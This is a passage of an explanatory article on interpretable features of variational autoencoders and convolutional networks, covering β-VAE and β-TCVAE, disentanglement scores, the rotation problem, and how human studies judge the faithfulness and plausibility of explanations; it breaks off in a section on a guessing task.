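# Interpretable features and explanations from variational and convolutional models of images and text, and how people judge them

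## The models, the features and the ways people judge them

A neural network turns each image or text it receives into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it produces an output. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody chooses what each number will represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this work to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons in a network could come to encode recognisable features of the concepts the network had learned.

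Researchers have presented the features of variational autoencoders and convolutional networks in many forms: sliders that change one property of a picture, topics, short word sequences, synthetic images, verbal labels, heatmaps over a photograph, altered photographs that flip a decision, and large sets of sparse features. They often show the result to people and ask whether it makes sense. But a person can find an explanation convincing, or even use it to guess correctly what the network will do, when the explanation is wrong about the network.

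### An image through a variational autoencoder

A computer stores a greyscale photograph of a dog, 64 pixels on a side, as a list of 4,096 brightness values. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder compresses such a list into a few numbers, say ten, and whose decoder rebuilds the photograph from them. The ten numbers are the latent code, and each of them is a latent dimension.

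For each of the ten latent dimensions, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a distribution of possible codes for the photograph. The network draws one code from this distribution by computing z = μ + σε in each dimension, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. If dimension 3 has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for the dog, and the noise is 0.6, then z is 2.3. Writing the draw this way separates the randomness from μ and σ, so training can work out how a small change to the encoder would have changed the result. The decoder takes the ten drawn numbers and produces 4,096 brightness values or, strictly, a probability distribution over them.

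Training adjusts both halves so as to maximise this quantity over the training images:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

x is the image, z is the code, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over images, and E is an average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The prior p(z) is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, and it is the same for every image. The first term rewards good reconstruction. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, it equals minus the squared pixel error, up to a scale factor and a constant (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. Together the two terms form a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image, so textbooks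 call L the evidence lower bound.

For Gaussian clouds the KL penalty has a simple form. Each dimension contributes

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

so dimension 3 of the dog's code, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, costs about 2.3. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing. But if the encoder gives those values for every photograph, the dimension also carries nothing, since the decoder receives the same noise whatever the picture was. A latent dimension has a price, in other words, and training tends to keep it in use only where it improves the reconstruction by more than that.

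To see what a dimension stands for, one can change its value from 2.3 to −1, keep the other nine numbers fixed and decode the result. In an autoencoder without the KL penalty, the new code may fall in a region that no training image occupied, where the output is meaningless. The penalty pulls all the clouds towards the same centre, which makes the codes between them more usable. However, the objective does not require dimension 3 to match one factor a person could name, such as the tilt of the dog's head. Researchers call the degree of such a match disentanglement.

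### The same image, and a sentence, through a convolutional network

A convolutional network (CNN) usually outputs a decision instead of a reconstruction, although a VAE's encoder may well use convolutional layers. The basic part of a CNN is the filter, a small grid of learned weights. As a 5 × 5 filter slides over the dog photograph, the network multiplies the 25 weights by the 25 pixel values beneath them at each position, adds up the products and adds a constant. This produces a grid of 3,600 numbers, one for each of the 60 × 60 positions. An activation function then transforms each number. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative value with zero. The result is a feature map, with high values where the local patch matches the filter's pattern.

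Pooling shrinks the map. In the usual scheme, according to *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), the network keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves a quarter of the numbers, here 30 × 30. Some networks take the average of the block instead. Pooling discards the pattern's exact position but keeps its approximate one. A layer holds many filters, each with its own map, or channel. The next layer's filters slide over all of these channels at once, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. After several such layers, a classifier takes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers for each class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities, such as 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat.

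Text works in much the same way, with words in place of pixels. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described a version with a single convolutional layer. Consider the sentence "the plot is thin but the acting is superb". The network looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each of the nine words. A filter of width 3 has 900 weights and slides over windows of three words, "the plot is", "plot is thin" and so on, seven in all. For the window that starts at word i it computes

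cᵢ = f(w · xᵢ:ᵢ₊₂ + b)

where xᵢ:ᵢ₊₂ is the three word vectors laid end to end, w the filter's weights, b a constant and f the activation function. Suppose the seven results are 0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 3.1. Max-over-time pooling keeps 3.1 and throws the rest away. Kim used 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5, so every sentence, long or short, arrives at the classifier as 300 numbers, from which softmax yields "positive" or "negative". Pooling by the maximum also leaves a trail: one can look up which window won, here "acting is superb".

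The filter processes words as vectors, and words with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings. In Kim's initial, ready-made vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fill the same slots in a sentence. When Kim let training adjust the vectors on film reviews, the nearest neighbour became "terrible". A list of the words a text filter responds to therefore partly reflects the vectors as well as the filter.

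### Units, and units with several meanings

A *unit* is a neuron, a filter's channel or a latent dimension whose activity someone wants to explain. A channel has a value at every position of the image, so saying that it responds to the dog photograph requires summarizing those values, for example by taking their maximum or average. Researchers can study a latent dimension by collecting images for which the encoder gives it a high value, or by changing it and observing how the decoder's output changes. A classifying CNN has no decoder, but researchers can look for inputs that activate a unit and trace the unit's effect on later layers.

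In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied single units of InceptionV1, an image-classifying CNN, and described some that respond to curves at a particular angle and another that responds to dog heads in any pose. They supported their account of the curve units with several tests, so it does not rest on anyone's impression of a picture. They optimised an image to excite the unit (a feature visualization), collected the photographs that excited it most, and drew artificial curves with different angles and radii. When they rotated the photographs, one unit's response faded as its neighbour's began. They also read the incoming weights, checked which later units used the curve units, and set weights by hand to see whether the result would behave like the original units. They acknowledged that these tests do not fully rule out a response to some other, rare stimulus.

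The same network contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, so Olah and colleagues argue that the unit is not detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. Polysemantic units are hard to label, and they also make the connections between units hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

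*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as dice and poetry, from "faceted" neurons, which respond to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. The paper concedes that this distinction is subjective, since no one has defined "shared meaning". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a polysemantic unit must respond strongly to two distinct concepts and interventions on those responses must change the model's behaviour for both. But they allow concepts that have no natural human description, so a unit might respond consistently to one concept and still seem, to the person inspecting it, to respond to unrelated things. A feature may also correspond to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many units' activations, rather than to a single unit.

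### Explaining a decision and explaining a unit

An explanation of a network can address one decision, such as why it called a photograph a dog, or a layer or unit, such as what channel 12 responds to. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) compares the first kind to a program's execution trace and the second to a description of the program's data structures. The two kinds also compress different things. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, performs about 10 billion operations on one image, and an explanation of one decision must pick out the few that mattered. The same network has only about 100 layers, with 64 to 2,048 channels each, and an explanation of a unit covers one channel's responses to every image it might receive.

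Heatmaps and counterfactual images are used to explain decisions. A heatmap estimates how much each part of an input mattered for the output, and a counterfactual image is a photograph altered to change the classifier's answer. Feature visualizations and verbal labels are used to explain units. Explaining a unit does not explain a decision, or vice versa. A label may describe channel 12 perfectly but be irrelevant to why the classifier answered "dog", because the classifier gives channel 12 almost no weight. Barez and colleagues point out that a map of influential pixels does not show how the network represents those pixels or what it does with them from layer to layer.

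### Three levels of evaluation and five forms of test

Most discussions of how to judge an explanation start from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it" and sorted alternative ways to evaluate explanations into three levels.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a system with real users on the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher counts the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim particularly want the results compared with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. It costs less, draws on a larger pool and suits general questions, such as which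 explanations people understand best under time pressure. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation replaces human judgement with an automated score, such as how few features the explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model in question is interpretable, but it can also be used when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They considered it an open problem which automated scores predict success on which real tasks.

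Within the two levels that involve people, the tests take a few recurring forms.

| Form | The participant's task | What a high score reflects | Score without any information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives an explanation a mark, say from 1 to 5 | Approval: clarity, trust, fit with expectations | No chance level; needs a control explanation |
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two explanations | Relative preference | 50%, which means no preference |
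| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output, or a unit's response, from an explanation and an input | How far the explanation lets a person anticipate the model | 1 in k for k options |
| Counterfactual simulation | Names a change to the input that would produce a given different output | Grasp of what the decision depends on | The success rate of arbitrary changes |
| Decision aid | Does the actual task with the system's help | Usefulness for the task | The person's own accuracy without help |

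Some forced choices have a right answer. For example, a participant may have to find the one word out of six that does not belong, where a random guess is right one time in six. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this kind of test as a form of forward simulation.

In forward simulation, the right answer is whatever the model does, correct or not, so participants can often beat blind guessing without using the explanation. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into dogs and cats and the participant has to predict its answer. Blind guessing gives 50%. If the classifier labels 80% of the test photographs "dog", a participant who always answers "dog" gets 80%. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanation and names the animal gets 90%. Participants' scores should therefore be compared with those of people who see the same photographs and no explanation. Guessing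 can also produce a high score when the test is small. Someone who guesses on ten two-way questions will get eight or more right about once in eighteen attempts.

Evaluating a decision aid also requires several baselines. If doctors do better with a prediction and an explanation than they do alone, the prediction may account for all of the improvement. Measuring the explanation's own effect requires a group that receives only the prediction.

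### Faithful and plausible

None of the forms in the table directly tests whether the explanation is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set out the terms now commonly used for this distinction. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausible* if it convinces people. It can be either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote and attached to a classifier will produce fluent reasons, with no guarantee that the classifier used them. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none if, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached reasons are the model's own.

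They conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject comparison with human-made "correct" explanations, which record what the model *should* have attended to. Agreement with these human-made explanations can mislead when the model has made a mistake, since a faithful explanation of a mistake ought to look odd.

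Success at a task does not show that an explanation is true either. In one invented example, a system explains a text classifier with a heatmap over the words. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the silly ones, and they make better decisions. Yet every heatmap is false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the classifier's answer.

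The invented system also creates a problem for forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list as a way to measure how closely an explanation matches a model's decisions. A participant who is shown the sentence about the superb acting and asked for the classifier's output can see that the review is favourable. Highlighted content words mean that the classifier labelled it correctly, and highlighted commas mean that it did not. Since there are only two possible labels, the participant can be right every time. An explanation can therefore get a perfect score by revealing the classifier's output without describing how the classifier reached it.

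An experimenter can block the leak by fixing the explanation of a unit before the participant sees any test image, so that it cannot carry a signal about each particular answer (though "responds to dogs" will still predict well for a unit that really responds to fur). For a single decision, the experimenter can ask participants what would happen if the highlighted words disappeared. The experimenter can also delete those words and run the classifier again, a check known as erasure, which needs no participants. However, heatmap tests of this sort assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse.

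Each of these checks could refute the explanation it tests, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of checks in general. It also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it must go wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard a strictly faithful interpretation as a "unicorn" and ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful *enough*.

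### Does human approval breed persuasion?

A plausible explanation might be unfaithful by accident. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) raised the more systematic concern that scoring methods by human judgement may lead a field to select unintentionally for unfaithful explanations.

Herman's argument rests on a distinction between descriptive and persuasive strategies. A *descriptive* strategy produces the most faithful explanation available in a given format, such as the decision tree that best imitates the network. A *persuasive* strategy gives up some of that faithfulness, often to suit users' preferences, knowledge or habits of thought. This includes ordinary simplification, such as fitting a tree 40 levels deep and cutting it down to 10 so that people can read it. The label also depends on how one defines the format. If the format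 was limited to trees of at most 10 levels from the start, the most faithful such tree counts as descriptive.

If people score explanations partly on whether they are simple or match what people already believed, methods that produce such explanations will score higher. Journals and conferences favour high scores, and other researchers imitate and build on the published methods. Over time the field adapts to its judges' preferences, and Herman expects that explanations will eventually score higher for matching a user's mistaken understanding of the model than for matching the model itself.

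This is a position paper without an experiment, and Herman states its central premise as an "if". Gilpin and colleagues, citing it a year later, report that human evaluations imply "a strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions", which is a firmer claim than Herman's. The argument depends on at least three empirical claims: that people's scores respond to something other than faithfulness, that publication and imitation follow those scores, and that adding more of what people like makes explanations less faithful. Herman says least about the third, although the conclusion depends on it. If the explanations people prefer also tend to be the faithful ones, selecting by approval would improve faithfulness too. If approval and faithfulness are unrelated, faithfulness would drift under selection, which is bad, but it would not steadily decline.

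Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a finding that users' satisfaction with explanations depended largely on their response time and had no clear relation with accuracy. This is consistent with the premise that approval depends on things other than faithfulness. It does not show that approval and faithfulness conflict, and accuracy is not the same as faithfulness.

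In a better test, the experimenters would plant the rule each classifier uses. They could train one network to recognise dogs by a small watermark in the corner of the photograph and another to recognise them by the snout, then offer people both explanations for both networks. On Herman's account, people should prefer the snout explanation for both. The account would be weakened if people preferred the watermark explanation for the watermark network about as readily as they preferred the snout explanation for the other. Participants would need a chance to discover which rule each network uses, for instance by watching each one classify a few photographs with the watermark removed; otherwise Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies and the design would determine the result. Testing the claim about selection would require a record of successive methods, with human scores and faithfulness measured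 separately. If both rose together over the years, Herman's drift would not have happened.

Herman does not propose to give up on human judges. One suggestion is to work in two steps: first produce the most faithful explanation without regard to the reader, then simplify it and keep track of what the simplification costs. Gilpin and colleagues ask for something close to this when they want methods compared along the whole curve from the most understandable version to the most complete. Herman's other suggestion is to write the user's expectations into the objective as an explicit term,

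C · Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

where y_user is the answer the user expects for an input, y_expl the answer the explanation implies, and C a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The pull towards the user then has a size that a researcher can see. Herman admits the catch, which is that any preference nobody thought to include goes on biasing the explanations as before.

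## Latent dimensions of variational autoencoders trained on images

Changing one number in the dog's latent code and decoding the result shows how that number affects the picture. It is less obvious why one number should control one recognisable property, or whether people learn the number's effect from such pictures.

### Traversals, exemplars and sliders

Researchers usually show what a latent dimension does with a *latent traversal*. They encode one photograph, say of a dog, and change one dimension in equal steps, perhaps from −3 to 3, while holding the others at their encoded values. They then print the decoded images in a row. If only the angle of the dog's head changes along the row, they may call the dimension "head angle". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares traversals with two other displays.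 *Exemplars* are groups of images in which the dimension is low, medium or high while the other dimensions vary freely. *Sliders*, one for each dimension, let a person change the code and see the image change immediately.

The decoder itself produces these pictures, so they accurately show what it does with those particular codes, but the name a person gives the dimension can still be wrong. A traversal shows the effect on one starting photograph, and a dimension that turns a dog's head might change the fur colour of a cat. Researchers also choose which traversals to print. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) set traversals of celebrity faces from their own model beside the most similar dimensions of a rival model, and showed only one side of a traversal when an attribute appeared only there. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*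 (2025), on galaxy images, prints the six most sensitive of ten dimensions. These are reasonable choices for a figure, but a reader can't tell from them how many of the remaining dimensions anyone could have named.

Some dimensions carry no information, so traversing one produces a row of identical images. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) detects such dimensions by plotting each one's KL penalty during training. Its preferred model has six dimensions, all of which carry information.

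### Raising the price of a dimension

Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE in 2017. It differs from the ordinary VAE by one multiplier in the objective:

L_β(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and researchers who want disentangled dimensions usually set β higher. Suppose that the encoder gives one dimension mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for some photograph. Its share of the KL penalty is

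½(1² + 0.5² − 1 − log 0.5²) = ½(0.25 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats

At β = 4, the penalty for a latent dimension with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is 3.27 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). To stay in use, the dimension has to reduce the reconstruction loss by more than that, on average over the training images. The encoder can lower the penalty to 2.17 nats by raising the standard deviation to 0.8, but the decoder then receives a noisier number.

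In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) proposed a reason why this pressure might sort an image's properties into separate dimensions. They treat each dimension as a noisy channel whose capacity the KL penalty limits. When capacity is scarce, the distributions of codes for different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes receives a code that could equally have come from another image. The resulting reconstruction error is small if the two images look alike, so training tends to place similar images next to each other in the latent space.

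Burgess and colleagues illustrated this with pictures of a single blurred spot whose horizontal and vertical positions varied. An ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four latent dimensions. In places, a small change in one dimension made the spot jump or produced two spots. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, and small steps along each moved the spot slightly.

A second experiment used dSprites, a set of small white shapes on a black background that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. Burgess and colleagues raised the allowed capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below about 5 nats the model encoded only position, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches the original poorly, pixel by pixel. It began encoding size at around 6 nats. By 15.4 nats the reconstructions had the right shape, and by 23.8 nats the right rotation too. However, this model received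 the true factors as its input and only had to learn how precisely to transmit each one. The experiment therefore shows the order in which factors become worth encoding as capacity grows, but not that an encoder that starts from pixels will find them separately.

The penalty in β-VAE also applies to information that the decoder needs. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that β-VAE reconstructs images less faithfully than the ordinary VAE. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), which covers 90 training runs with six architectures on five datasets, also reports a capacity bottleneck in β-VAE.

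### Penalising only the dependence between dimensions

Chen and colleagues split the KL penalty into parts to find out which of them does the useful work. Let n be the number of a training image, q(z) the average of the encoder's clouds over all the training images, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of dimension j alone. Since the prior treats the dimensions as independent, one can write

log [q(z|n) / p(z)] = log [q(z|n) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + log [∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) / ∏ⱼ p(zⱼ)]

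The intermediate terms cancel, so the two sides are equal. The left side, averaged over images and codes, is the KL penalty. The first term on the right averages to the mutual information between code and image, which measures how much information a code contains about the image it came from. The second averages to the *total correlation*, which is zero exactly when the latent dimensions are statistically independent across the dataset. The third measures, on average, how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the prior's bell curve.

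β-VAE multiplies all three by β and so discourages the code from carrying information about the image. β-TCVAE, the model that Chen and colleagues propose, applies the extra weight to the total correlation alone:

L_TC = L_VAE − (β − 1) · total correlation

Total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) depends on the whole training set. Chen and colleagues estimate it from each small batch of images with a weighted average, which is biased but needs no extra network. FactorVAE, an independent method with an equivalent objective, trains a second network to estimate it. On dSprites and synthetic 3D faces, β-TCVAE reached better disentanglement scores than β-VAE at the same quality of fit. The gap widened at high β, where β-VAE penalized information too strongly. Removing the mutual-information penalty made no significant difference, which supports the view that the total correlation is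 the term that matters.

### Disentanglement scores and the factors they need

The score that Chen and colleagues used is the *mutual information gap* (MIG), which they introduced in the same paper. For each known factor vₖ, such as horizontal position, it finds the latent dimension that carries the most information about the factor and subtracts the information carried by the runner-up:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

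K is the number of factors, I is mutual information and H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy, the information needed to specify its value. Horizontal position in dSprites takes 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If the most informative dimension carries 4 bits about it and the next most informative carries 1 bit, the factor scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A factor scores 0 if the top two dimensions carry the same amount of information about it.

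Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed the DCI scores, whose initials stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A researcher trains a simple model to predict each factor from the code and records how important each dimension was for each prediction. The disentanglement score asks whether a dimension is important for one factor only. For dimension i, with pᵢₖ the share of its total importance that goes to factor k, it is

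Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ pᵢₖ log_K pᵢₖ

and the overall score averages the Dᵢ, giving more weight to the more important dimensions. With two factors, a dimension whose importance splits 90 to 10 scores 0.53, and an even split scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction, to the dimensions used for each factor, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

The two measures can disagree. For example, one dimension might take 18 well-separated values, one for each combination of three shapes and six sizes, while no other dimension carries any information about either factor. MIG would give both factors a perfect score, even though a slider for that dimension would change shape and size together. DCI's disentanglement score would be lower because the dimension mixes two factors. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) makes the general point that representations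 can score highly on common measures while still being entangled. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) cites a finding that five of six measures agreed on dSprites, but only mildly on more realistic data.

Both scores need the true factors of every test image. Without recorded head angles, MIG cannot compute how much information a dimension carries about head angle, and DCI's predictor has no target. The factors are known for dSprites because its makers generated each image from them, but nobody has a complete list for photographs of faces. *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs* (2026), for example, scores its models against known factors on synthetic data, but its claim to separate background colour from skin tone in celebrity photographs rests on the researchers' own reading of the traversals.

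*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) automates part of that reading. It varies each latent dimension in turn, measures how much each part of the decoder's output changes, and displays the results as a heatmap, all without needing known factors. The heatmap shows where a dimension acts, but a person still has to work out what the change means.

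### The rotation problem

No score of this kind can come from the images alone, and neither can a guarantee that training will find the right dimensions. Take a code with two dimensions, z₁ and z₂, each an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that z₁ controls the angle of the dog's head and z₂ the colour of its fur. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

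Each new dimension also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The codes therefore have the same distribution as before the rotation, and a decoder that first rotates the axes back will produce the same photographs with the same probabilities. But the sliders for u₁ and u₂ each change both the head and the fur. The total correlation is zero in both versions, so this penalty cannot distinguish them either.

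Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any prior with two or more independent dimensions, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution of codes unchanged but make every new dimension depend on every old one. Unlabelled images alone therefore cannot determine which version is the disentangled one. Any method that succeeds must rely on something besides the distribution of the images, such as a restriction built into the model that happens to suit the data.

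The VAE has such a restriction. Its encoder chooses a separate noise level for each latent dimension but cannot correlate the noise across dimensions, so the posterior has a diagonal covariance matrix. Burgess and colleagues suggested that this might align the dimensions with the factors, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) developed the argument mathematically in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

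A linear decoder shows the effect. Let one step along a latent dimension move the image by a distance d in pixel space, and let the decoder's variance and β both be 1. Noise with standard deviation σ in that dimension adds ½σ²d² to the reconstruction loss and ½(σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the KL penalty. The sum is smallest at σ² = 1/(1 + d²), where it equals ½ log(1 + d²). Suppose that head angle has d = 3 and fur colour d = 1, and that the two move the image in perpendicular directions. With one dimension for each, the total is ½ log 10 + ½ log 2 = 1.50 nats. After the 45-degree turn both dimensions have d² = 5, and the total is log 6 = 1.79 nats. Training therefore favours the unturned axes by 0.29 nats per image. The turned code has a higher loss because both of its dimensions have the same amount of noise, so it can't encode head angle more precisely than fur colour, even though errors in head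 angle change the image more.

This answers the theorem only in part, because the diagonal posterior can explain why a VAE settles on particular axes but not why a person would pick the same ones. If head angle and fur colour had the same d, the two versions would have the same loss and the VAE would favour neither. Horizontal and vertical position come close to this case, since they always received equal shares in the capacity experiment. The VAE also favours directions that differ in their effect on pixels, much as principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and people may not have names for those directions. If the true factors had been u₁ and u₂, the photographs would have been the same, so the VAE would have chosen the same axes, and they would have been wrong.

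Giving the model some information about the factors removes the ambiguity more directly. For example, training can include pairs of photographs with the same head angle and different fur, and require one dimension to stay constant within each pair. The code z₁ meets this requirement, but u₁ and u₂ do not. This is weak supervision, since nobody has to measure a head angle. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* supplies auxiliary information about known factors, such as a galaxy's radius, and traversing the corresponding dimensions varies those factors.

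### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross and colleagues wanted a test that involved people and did not require known factors. In their *interactive reconstruction* task, a participant sees a starting image and a target image, which the same decoder produced from two different codes. The participant moves sliders, one for each latent dimension, until the starting image matches the target. The screen shows the percentage of agreement throughout. For the two synthetic datasets, a match meant 90% agreement, and participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

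The datasets were dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines curve is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave, so the five factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, Ross and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder, which has no KL penalty, an ordinary VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose five sliders control the five true factors. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Fifteen people worked on each dataset, and each answered five questions for all three models, in random order.

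| Dataset and model | MIG | DCI | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, plain autoencoder | .03 | .14 | .15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | .09 | .40 | .51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | .75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, plain autoencoder | .03 | .21 | .34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | .15 | .40 | .63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | .83 | 4.0 |

On both datasets, models with higher disentanglement scores had higher completion rates. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they set a strict significance threshold of p = .00011. The difference between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model meets this threshold on both datasets, but the VAE's differences from those two models do not. Even with perfectly disentangled sliders, participants left a quarter of the dSprites questions unsolved.

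Three more participants thought aloud as they worked. One named all five ground-truth sliders for dSprites on the first question, but could not make sense of the autoencoder's. With the VAE, they found a slider for size and two that moved the shape diagonally. Diagonal movement is roughly what one would expect from the rotation problem for horizontal and vertical position, although dSprites positions fill a square evenly instead of following a bell curve.

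### Handwritten digits

The more important test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose true factors are unknown. Ross and colleagues lowered the required agreement to 75%, allowed skipping after 45 seconds and gave each group of 15 people a single model and seven questions. With five latent dimensions, the completion rate was .38 for the plain autoencoder, .40 for the VAE, .62 for β-TCVAE and .51 for InfoGAN. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The best result, .73, came from a semi-supervised β-TCVAE that was trained with the digit labels and gave participants a separate control for choosing the digit. With ten dimensions, the plain autoencoder scored .35 and the semi-supervised model .71.

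The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder on these digits, despite its reputation, and participants rated it slightly harder. β-TCVAE did better, and Ross and colleagues describe their study as the first evidence that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. The evidence is thin for a method that uses no labels. A t-test on the reported means and standard deviations for β-TCVAE and the autoencoder gives a p-value of about .01, far above the paper's threshold. There is stronger evidence for the semi-supervised model's lead, with p below .0001 for the error that participants accumulated over time, but that model used labels.

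The exclusions also affect these completion rates. For MNIST, Ross and colleagues kept only people who had solved at least one of the seven questions, partly because some had never noticed the digit control and partly to remove those who gave up on very hard models. They kept 105 of 156 participants, including 88% of those given the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% of those given the ten-dimensional autoencoder. Counting the excluded people as solving nothing would lower the completion rate from .71 to about .62 for the semi-supervised model and from .35 to about .15 for the autoencoder. The exclusions therefore make the autoencoder look better than it was, and the real difference between the models is probably larger than the published one. On the synthetic datasets, participants had to answer the practice questions correctly before continuing, and Ross and colleagues kept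 everyone who finished.

### Did the participants understand the sliders?

A person can solve the task without understanding anything, by adjusting one slider until the agreement stops rising, then moving to the next. Several of the ten students who thought aloud while working with the MNIST models did this with the autoencoder. One found it so easy that they could have held a conversation at the same time.

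Ross and colleagues argue that understanding nonetheless explains the differences between models. Students who said they understood a slider knew in advance which way to move it, and often needed only one pass through the list. The online participants improved most consistently from the first questions to the last on the ground-truth and semi-supervised models. The students could also type a name next to each slider, but on average only 20% of them were able to name any given autoencoder dimension. For one dimension of the semi-supervised model, by contrast, students independently gave names such as "rotate", "Rotation" and "LR Skew". The names for β-TCVAE's dimensions agreed less and often referred to digits, as in "0-1" and "3-5-6", which suggests that those dimensions mixed the digit's identity with its style.

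A competing explanation is that β-TCVAE's sliders may cover a smaller range of pictures, so a random search may hit the target sooner, because the model reconstructs MNIST images less accurately than the autoencoder (a mean squared error of 25.4 against 15.5). Ross and colleagues reply that the semi-supervised model has a lower error than β-TCVAE (20.8) but a higher completion rate, and that the ground-truth model for Sinelines has no error and does best. These points are fair for those two models, but they don't rule out the explanation for the difference between β-TCVAE and the autoencoder, the comparison that matters most for unsupervised disentanglement. Hiding the agreement percentage and allowing one move per slider would make blind search much less effective and would test what participants had learned about each dimension.

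### Why the guessing task failed

As a baseline, Ross and colleagues used a more conventional forward simulation task. Participants saw an image beside exemplars or traversals of one hidden dimension, and guessed whether that dimension was low, medium or high for the image. Each version of the task had a separate group of 15 participants for each dataset, who answered two questions about each dimension of each model. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

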